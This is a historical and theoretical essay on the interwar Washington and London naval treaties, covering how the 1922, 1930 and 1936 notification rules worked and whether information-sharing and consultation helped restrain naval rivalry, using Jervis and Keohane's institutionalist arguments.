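# Transparency, Consultation and Reassurance in the Washington and London Naval Treaties

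## The naval treaties and the rivalry they were meant to calm

Between 1922 and 1936 the world's strongest naval powers limited their warships by treaty. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first agreement in Washington on 6 February 1922. It capped the tonnage of their battleships, halted most new battleship construction for about ten years and obliged the three largest navies to destroy existing ships and some they were still building. In 1930 the same five governments signed a second treaty in London that extended limits to smaller warships. Both sets of limits expired at the end of 1936, after Japan withdrew, and five years later Japan was at war with the United States and Britain.

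The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 produced resolutions deploring the cost of armaments but set no limits on arms. The historian Tadashi Nakatani (2021), in *Washington Conference 1921-1922*, considers the 1922 treaty the first to put a practical limit on the main fleets of great powers.

### The building race, 1916–1921

In naval usage, "capital ship" ordinarily meant a battleship or a battlecruiser. Battlecruisers carried battleship guns but were faster and had thinner armour. Governments compared navies mainly by counting capital ships, and after 1916 three governments planned to build many of them.

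The American plan came first. In August 1916, with Europe at war and the United States still neutral, President Woodrow Wilson signed a naval act that provided for 157 vessels in three years, including ten battleships and six battlecruisers. The fleet's purpose is less clear. Beiriger (2017), in *Building a Navy 'Second to None'*, found no consensus in the Senate debates. Some senators wanted to equal the Royal Navy, while others wanted a secure second place behind it. That September, Wilson told his adviser Edward House that he wanted a bigger navy than Britain's.

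Once the United States entered the war in April 1917, its allies needed destroyers to fight German submarines, so Congress changed the programme and the capital ships were delayed. Wilson revived the original plan in late 1918 and asked for a second three-year programme, which he used to put pressure on the British at the Paris peace conference. In March 1919 Admiral William Benson, the head of American naval operations, told the British navy minister, Walter Long, that if the British kept arguing as they had that morning, it would mean war between the two countries. Beiriger treats this as a short-lived outburst, which seems right, but the underlying quarrel was real, and the two governments postponed it without settling it. In April House told the British that Wilson would consider delaying ships not yet begun and suspending the second programme. In exchange, Britain backed American wishes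 on the League of Nations covenant.

Japan's "eight-eight" plan, meanwhile, called for eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. By November 1921 the Americans reckoned that one of the sixteen was in service, one had been launched, four more were under construction, two had materials waiting in the yards, and eight existed only on paper. The cost was severe for a country of Japan's means. A press cable from Tokyo in August 1920, *Japan's Armaments*, put military spending at about half of the government's revenue, though this newspaper figure is probably rough.

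Britain came out of the war with the world's largest fleet, but almost all of its ships were of old design. In March 1921 a member of Parliament asked how many capital ships in each navy would embody the lessons of the war if current building went ahead. The Admiralty answered that in 1924 Britain would have one, the United States eighteen and Japan eight (Hansard, 1921). By 1925 Japan would have eleven and Britain still only one.

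The Admiralty's remedy was to build four battlecruisers and four battleships, at a cost of £75 million, according to the history site Navy General Board. The Cabinet delayed the programme for months. In August 1921, Leo Amery asked the House of Commons for money for the first four ships. According to the newspaper report *Britain's Navy*, he said that Britain was only replacing obsolete vessels and was not competing with or challenging anyone.

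Amery may well have meant it, but four new British ships with the latest guns would have looked much the same from Washington or Tokyo whatever Britain's motive. Scholars of international relations call it a security dilemma when what one state does to defend itself makes another less safe. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, was addressing the same problem when he told the Washington conference that "one program inevitably leads to another", in the speech printed with President Harding's as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921).

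### Why each government wanted relief

*The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) ranks financial concerns as the largest motive for naval limitation among the victorious powers. In the United States, a wartime boom had given way to a deep recession, and voters wanted lower military spending. Senator William Borah of Idaho tried to cut the navy's funding and introduced a resolution calling on the president to hold an arms limitation conference. Warren Harding, who had succeeded Wilson in 1921, resisted at first, then took up the idea as his own. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the treaties, he told Hughes that they would talk sweetly to the other powers and, if that failed, say "God damn you, it's a race!" Congress might not have paid for such a race.

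For Britain, Nakatani writes, the worst outcome was a continued race in which the Royal Navy could only finish third. Since 1889 British governments had aimed at a fleet equal to any two others combined. After the war they settled for a "one-power standard", a fleet no weaker than that of the strongest single rival. An agreement that fixed equality with the United States would secure that standard without the expense of building for it, and in March 1922 the government assured the Commons that the treaty had done so (Hansard, 1922).

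Japan's role depended more on one man than the other powers' did. Katō Tomosaburō, an admiral and the serving navy minister, led the delegation to Washington. He held that Japan's defence rested on avoiding war with America through diplomacy. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds the calculation that a limit on Japan's fleet would also shrink the American fleet that threatened it. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who became prime minister in 1921, wanted to cut the budgets of both services. Many Japanese naval officers disagreed with both men, and Katō had to overrule officers in his own delegation.

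So each of the three powers had reasons to stop building that did not depend on trusting the other two, but none could safely stop alone.

### The Washington bargain

The conference opened on 12 November 1921, and Hughes named the ships he wanted destroyed at the first session. The United States would scrap fifteen capital ships under construction, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, along with most of its older battleships. Britain would give up its four new ships and many old ones. Japan would abandon the eight-eight plan. That afternoon, the Tampa Times carried the Associated Press total of 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. According to The Spectator (1921), Britain would keep 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10.

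Hughes based the proportions on existing strength and counted unfinished ships in proportion to how complete they were, which favoured the Americans. The Japanese delegation argued that the fleets actually in existence stood at 147 for Britain to 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan. Hughes wanted a ratio of 10:10:6 for the same three countries. The gap between 60 and 70 per cent was serious because Japanese planners believed they needed at least 70 per cent of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and American naval planners broadly agreed with this calculation. Katō accepted 60 per cent in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases on listed Pacific islands.

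Three months of bargaining produced three main treaties:

- The Five-Power Treaty limited the capital ships and aircraft carriers of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy.
- The Four-Power Treaty committed the United States, Britain, Japan and France to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific, and it replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan.
- The Nine-Power Treaty bound eight governments with interests in China neither to expand their privileges there nor to seek new exclusive ones, with China itself as the ninth party.

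France and Italy were in the naval treaty largely because Britain did not want to be the only European power under limits. The ceilings, as the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives them, were these:

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
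| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The shorthand "5:5:3" comes from the first three rows. Japan could have three tons of capital ship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Some accounts, including Somogyi and Blanton's, give 500,000 and 300,000 tons, the figures in Hughes's opening proposal. The limits rose during the talks, when Japan insisted on keeping the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had put on the scrap list. To keep the balance, the United States finished two more ships and Britain built two new ones.

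The capital-ship ceilings applied to replacement tonnage, so they limited the eventual size of the fleets rather than their size in 1922. Until replacement brought the fleets to those ceilings, each power kept a specified list of ships. Britain's came to about 559,000 tons once its two new ships were finished, somewhat over its eventual ceiling. A capital ship could normally be replaced twenty years after its completion. With a few exceptions, mainly for those two British ships and for France and Italy, no power could lay down a new one before November 1931. No new one could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches in calibre. The treaty took effect in August 1923, and navies then had six months to make the ships they were giving up unfit for combat and eighteen months to finish disposing of them.

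The tonnage limits required a common way to weigh ships, since each navy had its own method. The treaty used standard displacement, measured in tons of 2,240 pounds. This was the weight of the complete ship, manned and equipped for sea, with its ammunition and stores on board but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers. A navy could therefore load as much oil as it needed for a long ocean passage without using up its allowance.

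The parties also agreed that any future warship, other than an aircraft carrier, would count as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches.

The treaty did not limit the number of ships below that line. Hughes had proposed limiting the United States and Britain to 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan to 270,000, with separate totals for submarines, but the final text contains no such totals. A government could build as many 10,000-ton cruisers as its parliament would fund. The lack of a limit suited Britain, which relied on cruisers to guard the long sea routes of its empire, but it also left the most obvious opening for a new competition.

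### From Geneva to the end of 1936

The later history is mostly a history of attempts to close that opening, followed by Japan's departure.

- 1927, Geneva. The United States, Britain and Japan met to limit cruisers and other smaller warships, and failed to agree. France and Italy refused to take part in the negotiations.
- January to April 1930, London. The five powers agreed to lay down no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, with an exception for France and Italy. Under the text that NavWeaps reprints, the three largest navies also had to scrap or disarm nine more. The three accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got close to 70 per cent of American strength in these classes overall, but little more than 60 per cent in the heavy cruisers that both navies cared about most.
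- 29 December 1934, Washington. Japan gave notice that it would end the 1922 treaty. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Saito explained that his government wanted to do away with the ratio system, and he denied any intention of naval expansion. The treaty required two years' notice. Cordell Hull, by then the secretary of state, pointed out in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that the limits therefore held until the end of 1936.
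- December 1935 to 1936, London. Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain, failed to get it and walked out on 15 January 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without it.
- 31 December 1936. The 1922 treaty expired, along with the fleet limits agreed in 1930.

The 1922 treaty required the parties to report certain facts about new ships, gave them a right to call a conference if circumstances changed, and provided a lawful way to leave. The parties never set up an inspectorate in these fourteen years. No foreign officer had a right to enter a dockyard and measure a hull, and no clause penalized a government that built too much.

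Governments nonetheless did a good deal of what they had promised. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, in the first five years they scrapped ships as the treaty required, and finance ministers cut defence budgets. According to the same account, present-day historians broadly credit the treaties with better relations and lower spending, but hold that their success depended on international conditions, which were favourable in the 1920s and hostile in the 1930s. This makes the treaties harder to use as a model, because rivals who were short of money and in no hurry to fight might have behaved in much the same way without them. Did anything in the agreements themselves make governments comply, and did it make them feel safer?

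## The institutionalist argument: how a treaty can work without enforcement

If a government keeps a treaty that nobody enforces, the simplest explanation is that it wanted to do what the treaty requires anyway. Realists, who explain state behaviour by interests and power, largely accept this explanation. Institutionalists think that shared rules, reports and meetings also change what rivals believe about one another, and that a government whose beliefs have changed may build fewer ships even though its interests and power have not.

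### The security dilemma

The two camps largely agree that the underlying problem is the security dilemma, in which one state's defences make another less safe. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) illustrates it with British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald's assurance to the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." Jervis considered British wishes irrelevant, because a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade or cut off its colonies. The United States and Japan had a similar difficulty over the Philippines, then an American possession, since a fleet that could defend the islands could also threaten Japan at home.

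Jervis analyses the choice with two games in which each player either cooperates or defects. For navies, that means holding back or building. The games differ only in how the players rank the two best outcomes:

| Outcome for a government | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | best | second |
| It builds, the rival holds back | second | best |
| Both build | third | third |
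| It holds back, the rival builds | worst | worst |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so better information about the rival doesn't change the decision. In the Stag Hunt, the better choice depends on what the rival will do. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, building alone at 3, both sides building at 2, and holding back alone at 1, and believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*. The expected value of holding back is then 4*p* + (1 − *p*), and that of building is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −2 instead of 1, *p* has to exceed four fifths. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government could move from building to restraint with no change in what it wants, either because it has become more confident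 in its rival or because a mistake would now do it less harm.

Repetition makes the two games more alike. If the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, each has a reason to forgo a quick gain. Jervis adds that breaking one large bargain into many small ones helps, because each side can then check the other's conduct at every step and loses little if the other cheats. The 1922 treaty was somewhat like this, with staged deadlines for scrapping ships and a ship-by-ship schedule for replacing them.

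Planners do not always consider mutual restraint. In a British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, W. G. Nicholson weighed whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan frontier. He worked through the cases in which Britain built, Russia built, or both did, and favoured building. The case in which neither built does not appear. A conference on limiting arms at least forces officials to discuss that case.

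### What a regime supplies

Scholars of international relations call an arrangement of this kind a "regime". The standard definition, from Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actor expectations converge". In a security regime, rival states share rules and expectations that lead them to hold back militarily because they expect others to do so. Reciprocity is essential, so a state that holds back only because it has no money, or because a stronger neighbour would stop it, is not taking part in a regime.

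The clearest historical example is the Concert of Europe, the system of great-power cooperation that followed Napoleon's defeat. Jervis (1985) writes in *From Balance to Concert* that the powers "did not play the game as hard as they could". They met often, told one another their plans, and often promised not to seek exclusive gains when they intervened in smaller countries. Such cases are rare. Security regimes are harder for governments to build than trade regimes because a mistake about a rival's army or fleet can be impossible to repair.

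Robert Keohane's *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) gives the most developed account of how rules can work without enforcement. Keohane compares regimes to contracts between firms that expect to keep doing business with each other. Governments often bend or renegotiate the rules and rarely enforce them. The rules are still useful because they give each party stable expectations about the others and a settled way to bargain when circumstances change.

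Much of this value lies in information. Keohane borrows the economists' example of the used-car market, in which a buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one may refuse to buy, even though an honest sale would have benefited both sides. Navies had the same problem, since each knew the true weight of its own ships but could only estimate the others'. Some governments may also sign in bad faith, or sign honestly and later find that they cannot deliver. An agreement can also encourage worse behaviour, as insurance can make an owner careless. The closest naval example is probably the 10,000-ton cruiser, which became more attractive once battleships were scarce.

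To help with these problems, an agreement must "specify what constitutes cooperation and what constitutes cheating," a phrase Keohane takes from Arthur Stein. The definition of standard displacement did this for the size of warships.

Keohane set out to explain why governments want regimes, and explicitly left their effects for others to study. Most of his examples come from trade and finance. His article gives good reason to think that reporting and meetings might have calmed the naval powers, but no evidence that they did.

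### Two scholars on the naval treaties

Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994), which deals directly with the naval treaties, emphasizes political settlement. Goldman distinguishes two strategies of arms control, one that combines limits on forces with the settlement of political conflicts and one that relies on technical limits alone. Goldman thinks Cold War theorists conceived of arms control too narrowly because they were preoccupied with the superpowers and nuclear weapons, and that between the wars it could be a means of restructuring relations among the powers. On this view, the Four-Power and Nine-Power treaties matter as much as the tonnage limits. The publisher's summary mentions neither exchanges of information nor regular conferences, so it gives no grounds for citing the thesis in support of them. The thesis fits at least as well with a different explanation, that the powers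 could limit their fleets because they had temporarily settled the disputes they might have fought over.

Jervis calls the treaties perhaps the most ambitious attempt, and an "at least temporarily successful" one, to build a system that helped both sides defend themselves. But the mechanism is geographical. With three-fifths of the American tonnage, Japan could not expect to beat the American fleet except near its own islands. With American bases in the western Pacific unfortified, the United States could not easily attack Japan. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". Until 1930 Japan could also build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked, to wear down an American fleet crossing the ocean. On this reading, the lack of limits on these ships, which encouraged a new competition in cruisers, also helped Japan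 feel safe.

Neither scholar, then, treats reporting or consultation as the main reason the treaties worked. The claim that reporting and consultation mattered applies Keohane's general theory to the naval case, and it needs evidence from that case.

### The argument step by step

Applied to navies, the argument has four premises:

1. Rivals arm partly because they are uncertain about what the others have and intend.
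2. Rules and regular meetings reduce that uncertainty.
3. When uncertainty is lower, a government can hold back without great danger.
4. When governments hold back, they confirm one another's expectations and make further restraint easier.

Realists reply that the rules only record what power and interest have already decided. The naval ratios seem to fit this view. A graduate essay on the website Global Maritime History calls the treaty's ranking of the powers "an inevitable record of political and military reality". It also reports the historian John Ferris's argument that the treaty reduced the Royal Navy at the same rate as continued building abroad would have. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes Hughes as wanting limits that suited a Congress unwilling to pay for a vigorous build-up. Waltz (2000) examined the broader belief that institutions "smooth the way to peace" and concluded that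 realism still explained more. Justin Logan, in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*, quotes the realist John Mearsheimer's judgement that institutionalism has been "swallowed up" by realism because it starts and ends with power and interest.

The objection takes a different form at each step, and it does not have the same force throughout.

A realist would dispute the premise about uncertainty, arguing that the United States and Japan armed against each other because they wanted incompatible things in China and the Pacific, and that each understood the other well enough. Better information can even make matters worse if it reveals hostility. Jervis concedes much of this. Germany's fleet before 1914 really was aimed at Britain, and in the 1930s British leaders who were alert to the security dilemma mistook Hitler for an insecure defender of the existing order. The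 institutionalist can reply that the premise treats uncertainty as only part of the cause. Governments with a real quarrel may still buy more arms than the quarrel requires if each assumes the worst about the other. Britain's replacement ships of 1921 are a fair example of what could set off such excess buying.

Reports and meetings also face more practical objections. A government that writes its own reports can lie or leave out what it wants to hide, and giving a rival enough access to prevent this may show it where to strike. Tonnage figures also don't show what a government intends. The British foreign secretary George Canning called conferences "useless if we are in agreement, dangerous if we are not." Jervis, who quotes this remark, answers that lying becomes harder as governments exchange more information of more kinds. The article's best evidence comes from the Cold War, when American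 and Soviet officials met in a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance with their nuclear agreements. Sometimes one side stopped or changed an activity that the other had questioned, and sometimes it persuaded the other that the activity was allowed.

I think the institutionalists' best reply is that a rule gives governments a standard for judging ambiguous behaviour. If they have agreed on a limit of 10,000 tons, a 12,000-ton cruiser is a breach, whereas without a treaty a rival can only guess at its purpose. Jervis admits that keeping to agreements is a somewhat artificial measure of cooperation, but finds it more useful than trying to judge motives. A realist can accept all this and still doubt that such rules made anyone hold back.

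Restraint can be unsafe because battleships last for twenty years, longer than cabinets do. Jervis grants that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that even perfect inspection could not rule out a later change of aims. If restraint was safe in the 1920s, a realist would credit the width of the Pacific and exhausted treasuries before any treaty. The institutionalist reply is that a government does not have to trust a rival for twenty years if it can count on seeing a new programme early enough to answer it. With that much warning, neither side can expect to exploit the other for long, so the choice is between both building and both holding back. Warships allow such warning because they take years to build and are hard to hide. But warning helps only a government that still has the shipyards, skilled workers and votes to respond, and a long building holiday wears down all three.

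The last premise, that one state's restraint encourages restraint in others, looks the weakest, because outsiders can read restraint as necessity. Jervis suggests that this happened when the United States cut its spending on strategic weapons between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. Soviet leaders probably thought that the Vietnam War and public opinion had forced the cuts, so they saw no commitment to mutual restraint and no reason to reciprocate. Every naval staff in the 1920s knew that the other governments were short of money. Unless a government gave up something that a hostile state would have kept, the others could learn little about its aims from its restraint. Jervis also finds that states tend to underrate how far others are cooperating, which slows the growth of mutual restraint even when the restraint is sincere.

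Institutionalists answer partly by pointing to durability. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane argues that states can maintain a regime under less favourable conditions than they needed to create it, so rules may outlast the balance of power that produced them. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) ask realists whether they think leaders who invest in institutions are deluded. The question is reasonable, and the naval powers did keep returning to negotiations. But their persistence shows only that they expected some benefit, and equal status with Britain or a smaller naval budget would have been sufficient.

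### Did the Washington system meet Jervis's conditions?

Jervis sets out four conditions for a security regime. The major powers must prefer regulated to unregulated competition, and each must believe that the others share this preference. None may believe that it must expand to be safe. All must regard war and unrestrained rivalry as expensive.

In 1922 the three largest naval powers clearly met the condition about preferences, for the financial and political reasons that had brought them to Washington. France and Italy were less committed and stayed out of the Geneva talks in 1927. By December 1934, when Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, its government preferred to have no ratios at all.

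It is much harder to say whether each believed the same of the others. Officers in Katō Tomosaburō's own delegation did not share his trust in diplomacy with America, and a belief that depends on which faction holds office is a weak basis for a regime.

The idea that safety requires expansion also had supporters outside Japan. In 1920 the US Navy's General Board, its senior advisory body, declared that "A nation must advance or retrocede in world position." Neither government acted on such a view in the Pacific during the 1920s, but in September 1931 Japanese troops began to seize Manchuria. Jervis attributes Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia partly to its need for supplies that no international authority could guarantee, and no amount of naval data would have met that need.

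The memory of 1914–1918 made Britain and France dread another war, and the United States also feared one considerably, though less than they did. Japan had fought little in that war, so it was probably more worried about the cost of a naval arms race.

By this rough test the system was a security regime, or close to one, for about nine years. Jervis does not count it as a concert, a more demanding form of cooperation. He dates the concert that followed the First World War to 1919–1920 and doubts that it ever properly existed. His account of why concerts decay still fits the naval case fairly well. Concerts form among the victors of a great war, who remember their losses and fear the defeated enemy, and they weaken as memory and fear fade. All five naval powers had been on the winning side in 1918, but Germany no longer had a fleet that could threaten them, so at sea they lacked the common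 danger that had held the victors of 1815 together.

The timing is consistent with both theories. An institutionalist can say that the regime worked until the conditions it depended on broke down around 1931, while a realist can say that those conditions account for everything the regime seemed to achieve. Choosing between these accounts requires looking at what officials did with the rules while the treaties were in force.

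### Four predictions

If information, consultation and steadier expectations really held the navies back, the records of the period should show the following.

1. Naval staffs and ministers based their estimates of rival fleets on notified data, meaning the facts that the treaties obliged governments to report about their ships. The prediction fails if planners relied on attachés, newspapers and decoded telegrams and filed the official figures away.

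2. Fear of rivals fell, in confidential papers as well as in speeches. It should have fallen most between treaty partners, and most for the kinds of ship that the treaties limited. A general easing of fear in a quiet decade would suit the realists just as well.

3. Governments took disputes to a conference before they took them to the shipyard. A government alarmed by another's cruisers should have asked for talks first and ordered ships only if the talks failed.

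4. Building departed from worst-case planning. Governments should have built less than they would have needed if they had assumed that rivals would cheat, or would build everything the treaties allowed. An empty treasury produces the same result, so the cases to look for are those in which a government had the money and still held back.

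## What the treaties required navies to tell one another

Naval staffs could rely on official notices only if the notices covered the ships they worried about and arrived in time to affect their own plans. The 1922 rules did not require notice of any cruiser, destroyer or submarine that a power built for itself. The 1936 rules covered nearly all warships and required governments to describe each one four months before work on it began. But by then the signatories had stopped limiting the number of ships, and Japan had left the system.

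### Three sets of rules

The technical chapter of the Washington treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States (1922), required each power to tell the others "promptly" which capital ships and aircraft carriers it was replacing, when its government authorised the new ships, when it laid their keels and when it finished them, though no clause defined "promptly". Each power also had to give each new ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline).

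For years this rule applied to few ships because of the halt to most new battleship construction. The treaty also listed the battleships by name, so navies didn't need a notice to know how many a rival would own.

Article XVI required a party to report warships of any type that it built for a government outside the treaty. Britain therefore had to report a cruiser that a British yard built for Chile, but not an identical cruiser for the Royal Navy. The drafters probably wanted to stop a power from building a reserve of ships under a foreign name, since Article XVII also forbade a party at war to take over such vessels.

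Article 10 of the 1930 treaty filled most of the gap. According to the text on NavWeaps, it required a report on each new cruiser, destroyer and submarine within a month of laying the keel, and another within a month of completion. Ships of 600 tons or less were exempt, as were slow, lightly armed ships of up to 2,000 tons that carried no torpedoes.

In the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, signed in London on 25 March 1936, the United States, France and Britain, with several of its dominions and India, agreed to tell one another much more about their navies.

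| | 1922 | 1930 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships covered | Replacement capital ships and carriers; any warship built for an outsider | Cruisers, destroyers, submarines | All of these, plus yearly lists of minor and auxiliary ships |
| First notice due | "Promptly" | Within one month after the keel | Annual programme by the end of April; particulars four months before the keel |
| Size | Displacement, length, beam, draught | The same | The same |
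| Guns | Nothing | Calibre of the largest | Number and calibre of all guns of 3 inches or more; rough number of smaller ones |
| Speed and engines | Nothing | Nothing | Designed speed, horsepower, type of machinery and fuel |
| Torpedoes, mines, aircraft | Nothing | Nothing | Number of torpedo tubes, ability to lay mines, rough number of aircraft |
| Armour | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alterations to finished ships | Nothing | Nothing | Every January |
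| Could work start before the others had the notice? | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row shows the biggest change. Under the first two treaties a government could build first and report afterwards, but under Article 13 of the 1936 treaty it could not lay a keel until four months after every other party had received both the annual programme and the ship's particulars. Article 17 prohibited any ship that had not appeared in a programme. If the designers made an important change before the keel was laid, Article 16 restarted the four-month wait.

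The drafters also prevented disputes over delays in transmission by counting a notice as delivered on the day a government handed it to the other parties' diplomats in its own capital. The recipients had to keep it confidential until the sender published it, so the system informed foreign admiralties without necessarily informing newspapers or parliaments.

### One cruiser under each set of rules

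Suppose a navy plans to lay down an 8,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns on 1 September 1938 and, for comparison, that each treaty's rules applied on that date.

The navy does not have to tell the other powers about the ship under the 1922 rules, because it is neither a capital ship nor a carrier and the navy is building it for its own use. Under the 1930 rules, the navy must tell them by 1 October, a month after work has started.

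The 1936 treaty defined a month as thirty days, so four months' notice meant 120 days. If a keel was to be laid on 1 September, the government had to send the ship's particulars by 4 May. It also had to include the ship in its annual programme, due by 30 April. The other powers therefore learned the ship's size, speed and guns 150 days earlier than under the 1930 rules, while the government could still cancel it cheaply. If the designers then chose different guns and the navy reported the change on 1 July, the keel could not be laid until 29 October.

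A notice in the spring could at least shape a rival's next annual budget, though four months is short compared with the years a large warship takes to build.

### What the lists left out

None of the three lists included armour, although armour largely determines which guns can sink a battleship and from what distance. The drafters of 1936 had armour in mind, since their definition of an auxiliary vessel excludes any ship "designed for protection by armour plate". They asked for the type of fuel but not the quantity, so a rival could not work out how far a ship could sail. They also asked for the number of torpedo tubes but not the range of the torpedoes.

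The most likely explanation is that admiralties were willing to share information that helped other navies count their ships, but not information that would help sink them. This is one way to handle the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance may also expose a weakness. A treasury could use the notices to judge how many ships it had to match, but an admiral planning a battle would still have lacked much of the information he wanted.

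The declared dimensions provided a check on the declared weight, because a floating ship displaces its own weight of water, and 35 cubic feet of sea water weigh about one ton. A solid block the size of a hypothetical cruiser 550 feet long and 60 feet wide, with a draught of 17 feet, would displace about 16,000 tons. If the curved hull fills half the block, the ship weighs about 8,000 tons. A navy that built a 10,000-ton ship and declared 8,000 would also have to falsify a dimension or claim an unusually slender hull. Draught was probably the easiest figure to falsify, since it changes whenever a ship takes on fuel.

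### Why reporting grew as limits on numbers disappeared

The 1922 treaty fixed how many battleships each power could have, so its text supplied most of the information that mattered about them. The 1930 treaty set tonnage totals for the smaller classes in the three largest navies. Checking those totals required adding up the ships, and notices sent after the event were good enough for that.

The 1936 treaty kept only qualitative limits, meaning limits on the size and guns of each ship. A battleship could not exceed 35,000 tons, for example, but a party could build as many as it could afford. The other parties could learn how many it planned to build only from notices or from their own intelligence.

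Even officers who disliked disarmament wanted such notices. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study of agreements between the wars, finds that the Admiralty pressed for Britain's 1935 naval pact with Germany, which held the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one and provided for a continuing exchange of information. According to the study, British admirals had little interest in disarmament as such but wanted concrete facts about German building and some control over it.

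But advance notice was a weaker protection than a limit. Article 26 of the 1936 treaty let a party depart from its own programme when circumstances changed, but lawful building by another party did not count as a change. If one government filed its programme early in 1938 and another waited until 30 April to declare five battleships, the first could not respond with new ships until it filed again, in January 1939 at the earliest, and could not lay a keel until that May. The second could start at the end of August 1938. The rules gave a small advantage to whichever government filed last, though an eight-month lead matters less for a ship that takes several years to finish.

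The signatories still thought the system of advance notice worth keeping for its own sake, and in an additional protocol they expressed the hope that it would continue by international agreement after the treaty expired. This committed them to nothing, but they expressed the hope only for the notices, not for the limits on guns or tonnage.

### Two agreements that relied on notice alone

Greece and Turkey had already tried giving each other notice of their naval plans without limiting their fleets. *Turkish-Greek Naval Power Rivalry in the Shadow of the Population Exchange* (Tağmat, 2024) describes how competing naval orders pushed the two countries towards war in 1929, while they were still arguing over the property of the populations they had exchanged after 1923. The Greek navy most feared the *Yavuz*, a former German battlecruiser that Turkey was repairing. Kollaros, in *How Venizelos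 dealt with Kemal’s “Blue Homeland”*, puts its displacement at about twice that of the Greek armoured cruiser *Averoff*.

In October 1930 the two governments signed a protocol requiring each to tell the other six months before ordering or laying down a warship. The notice was meant to give both sides time to explain themselves and head off a naval race. Turkey and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1931. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study, ratios were close to impossible in both cases because the countries' ships and coastlines differed so much.

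The protocols required notice of orders as well as keel-layings, which made sense for countries that bought warships abroad. Once Turkey had signed a contract with an Italian yard, notice of the keel-laying would have come too late for Greece to talk Turkey out of the purchase.

Both agreements appear to have held. The American study found no violations, and the Turkish–Soviet agreement lasted until Moscow ended it in 1945, long after the Washington limits had lapsed. But the six months' notice probably deserves little of the credit. Greece could not afford a race, and its prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, was prepared to accept a slight Turkish advantage at sea. The protocol accompanied a treaty that settled the property disputes, and both countries were wary of Italy. Venizelos had also kept naval aircraft out of the agreement, and Kollaros suspects that he meant to move the competition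 into the air. Rivals can keep a promise of advance notice without agreeing on a ratio, as the protocols show, but Greece and Turkey had just settled their main quarrel.

### Japan's refusal in 1938

Japan refused to sign the London treaty in 1936 because it would not accept limits on the size of ships without equal limits on their number. That December its navy minister told party representatives that the navy intended to keep its shipbuilding secret. Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, reported the speech to Washington. He added that foreign naval attachés thought battleships of 50,000 tons were possible, and that the British had information about tests of 18-inch guns.

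In January 1937, Britain asked Japan for a smaller assurance, that it would keep to 14-inch guns on battleships. According to Hull (1937), in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*, Japan repeated its objection to limits on quality without limits on quantity. Because Japan did not agree by April, the limit rose to 16 inches for everyone under Article 4 of the new treaty.

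On 7 February 1938 Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons that there were "persistent and cumulative reports" of Japanese ships beyond the treaty limits (Hansard, 1938). One member had asked about battleships of 43,000 tons. On 5 February the British, American and French ambassadors in Tokyo had delivered parallel notes. The British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), asked for a reply by 20 February. If Japan did not reply, or did not give the information and assurances requested, Britain would have to assume that Japan was building or had authorised ships outside the limits, and would "resume full liberty of action".

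Japan declined on 12 February. According to the summary in the Press Association's *Details Refused*, Japan complained in its reply that the three powers were treating it as the violator of a treaty it had never signed, and denied that anyone could logically infer oversized ships from a refusal to give information. In an accompanying statement, Japan argued that a country with a smaller navy than Britain's or America's could not risk disclosing its plans, and that limits on size alone would only push governments to build more ships. Two days earlier, a Japanese spokesman had said in a Press Association report that answering would in effect bind Japan to the size limits, while refusing would give the others a pretext to expand.

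These arguments have some force, since a weaker navy may well depend more on surprise, and Japan had no legal duty to answer. But the others still had to decide what they could reasonably conclude from the refusal.

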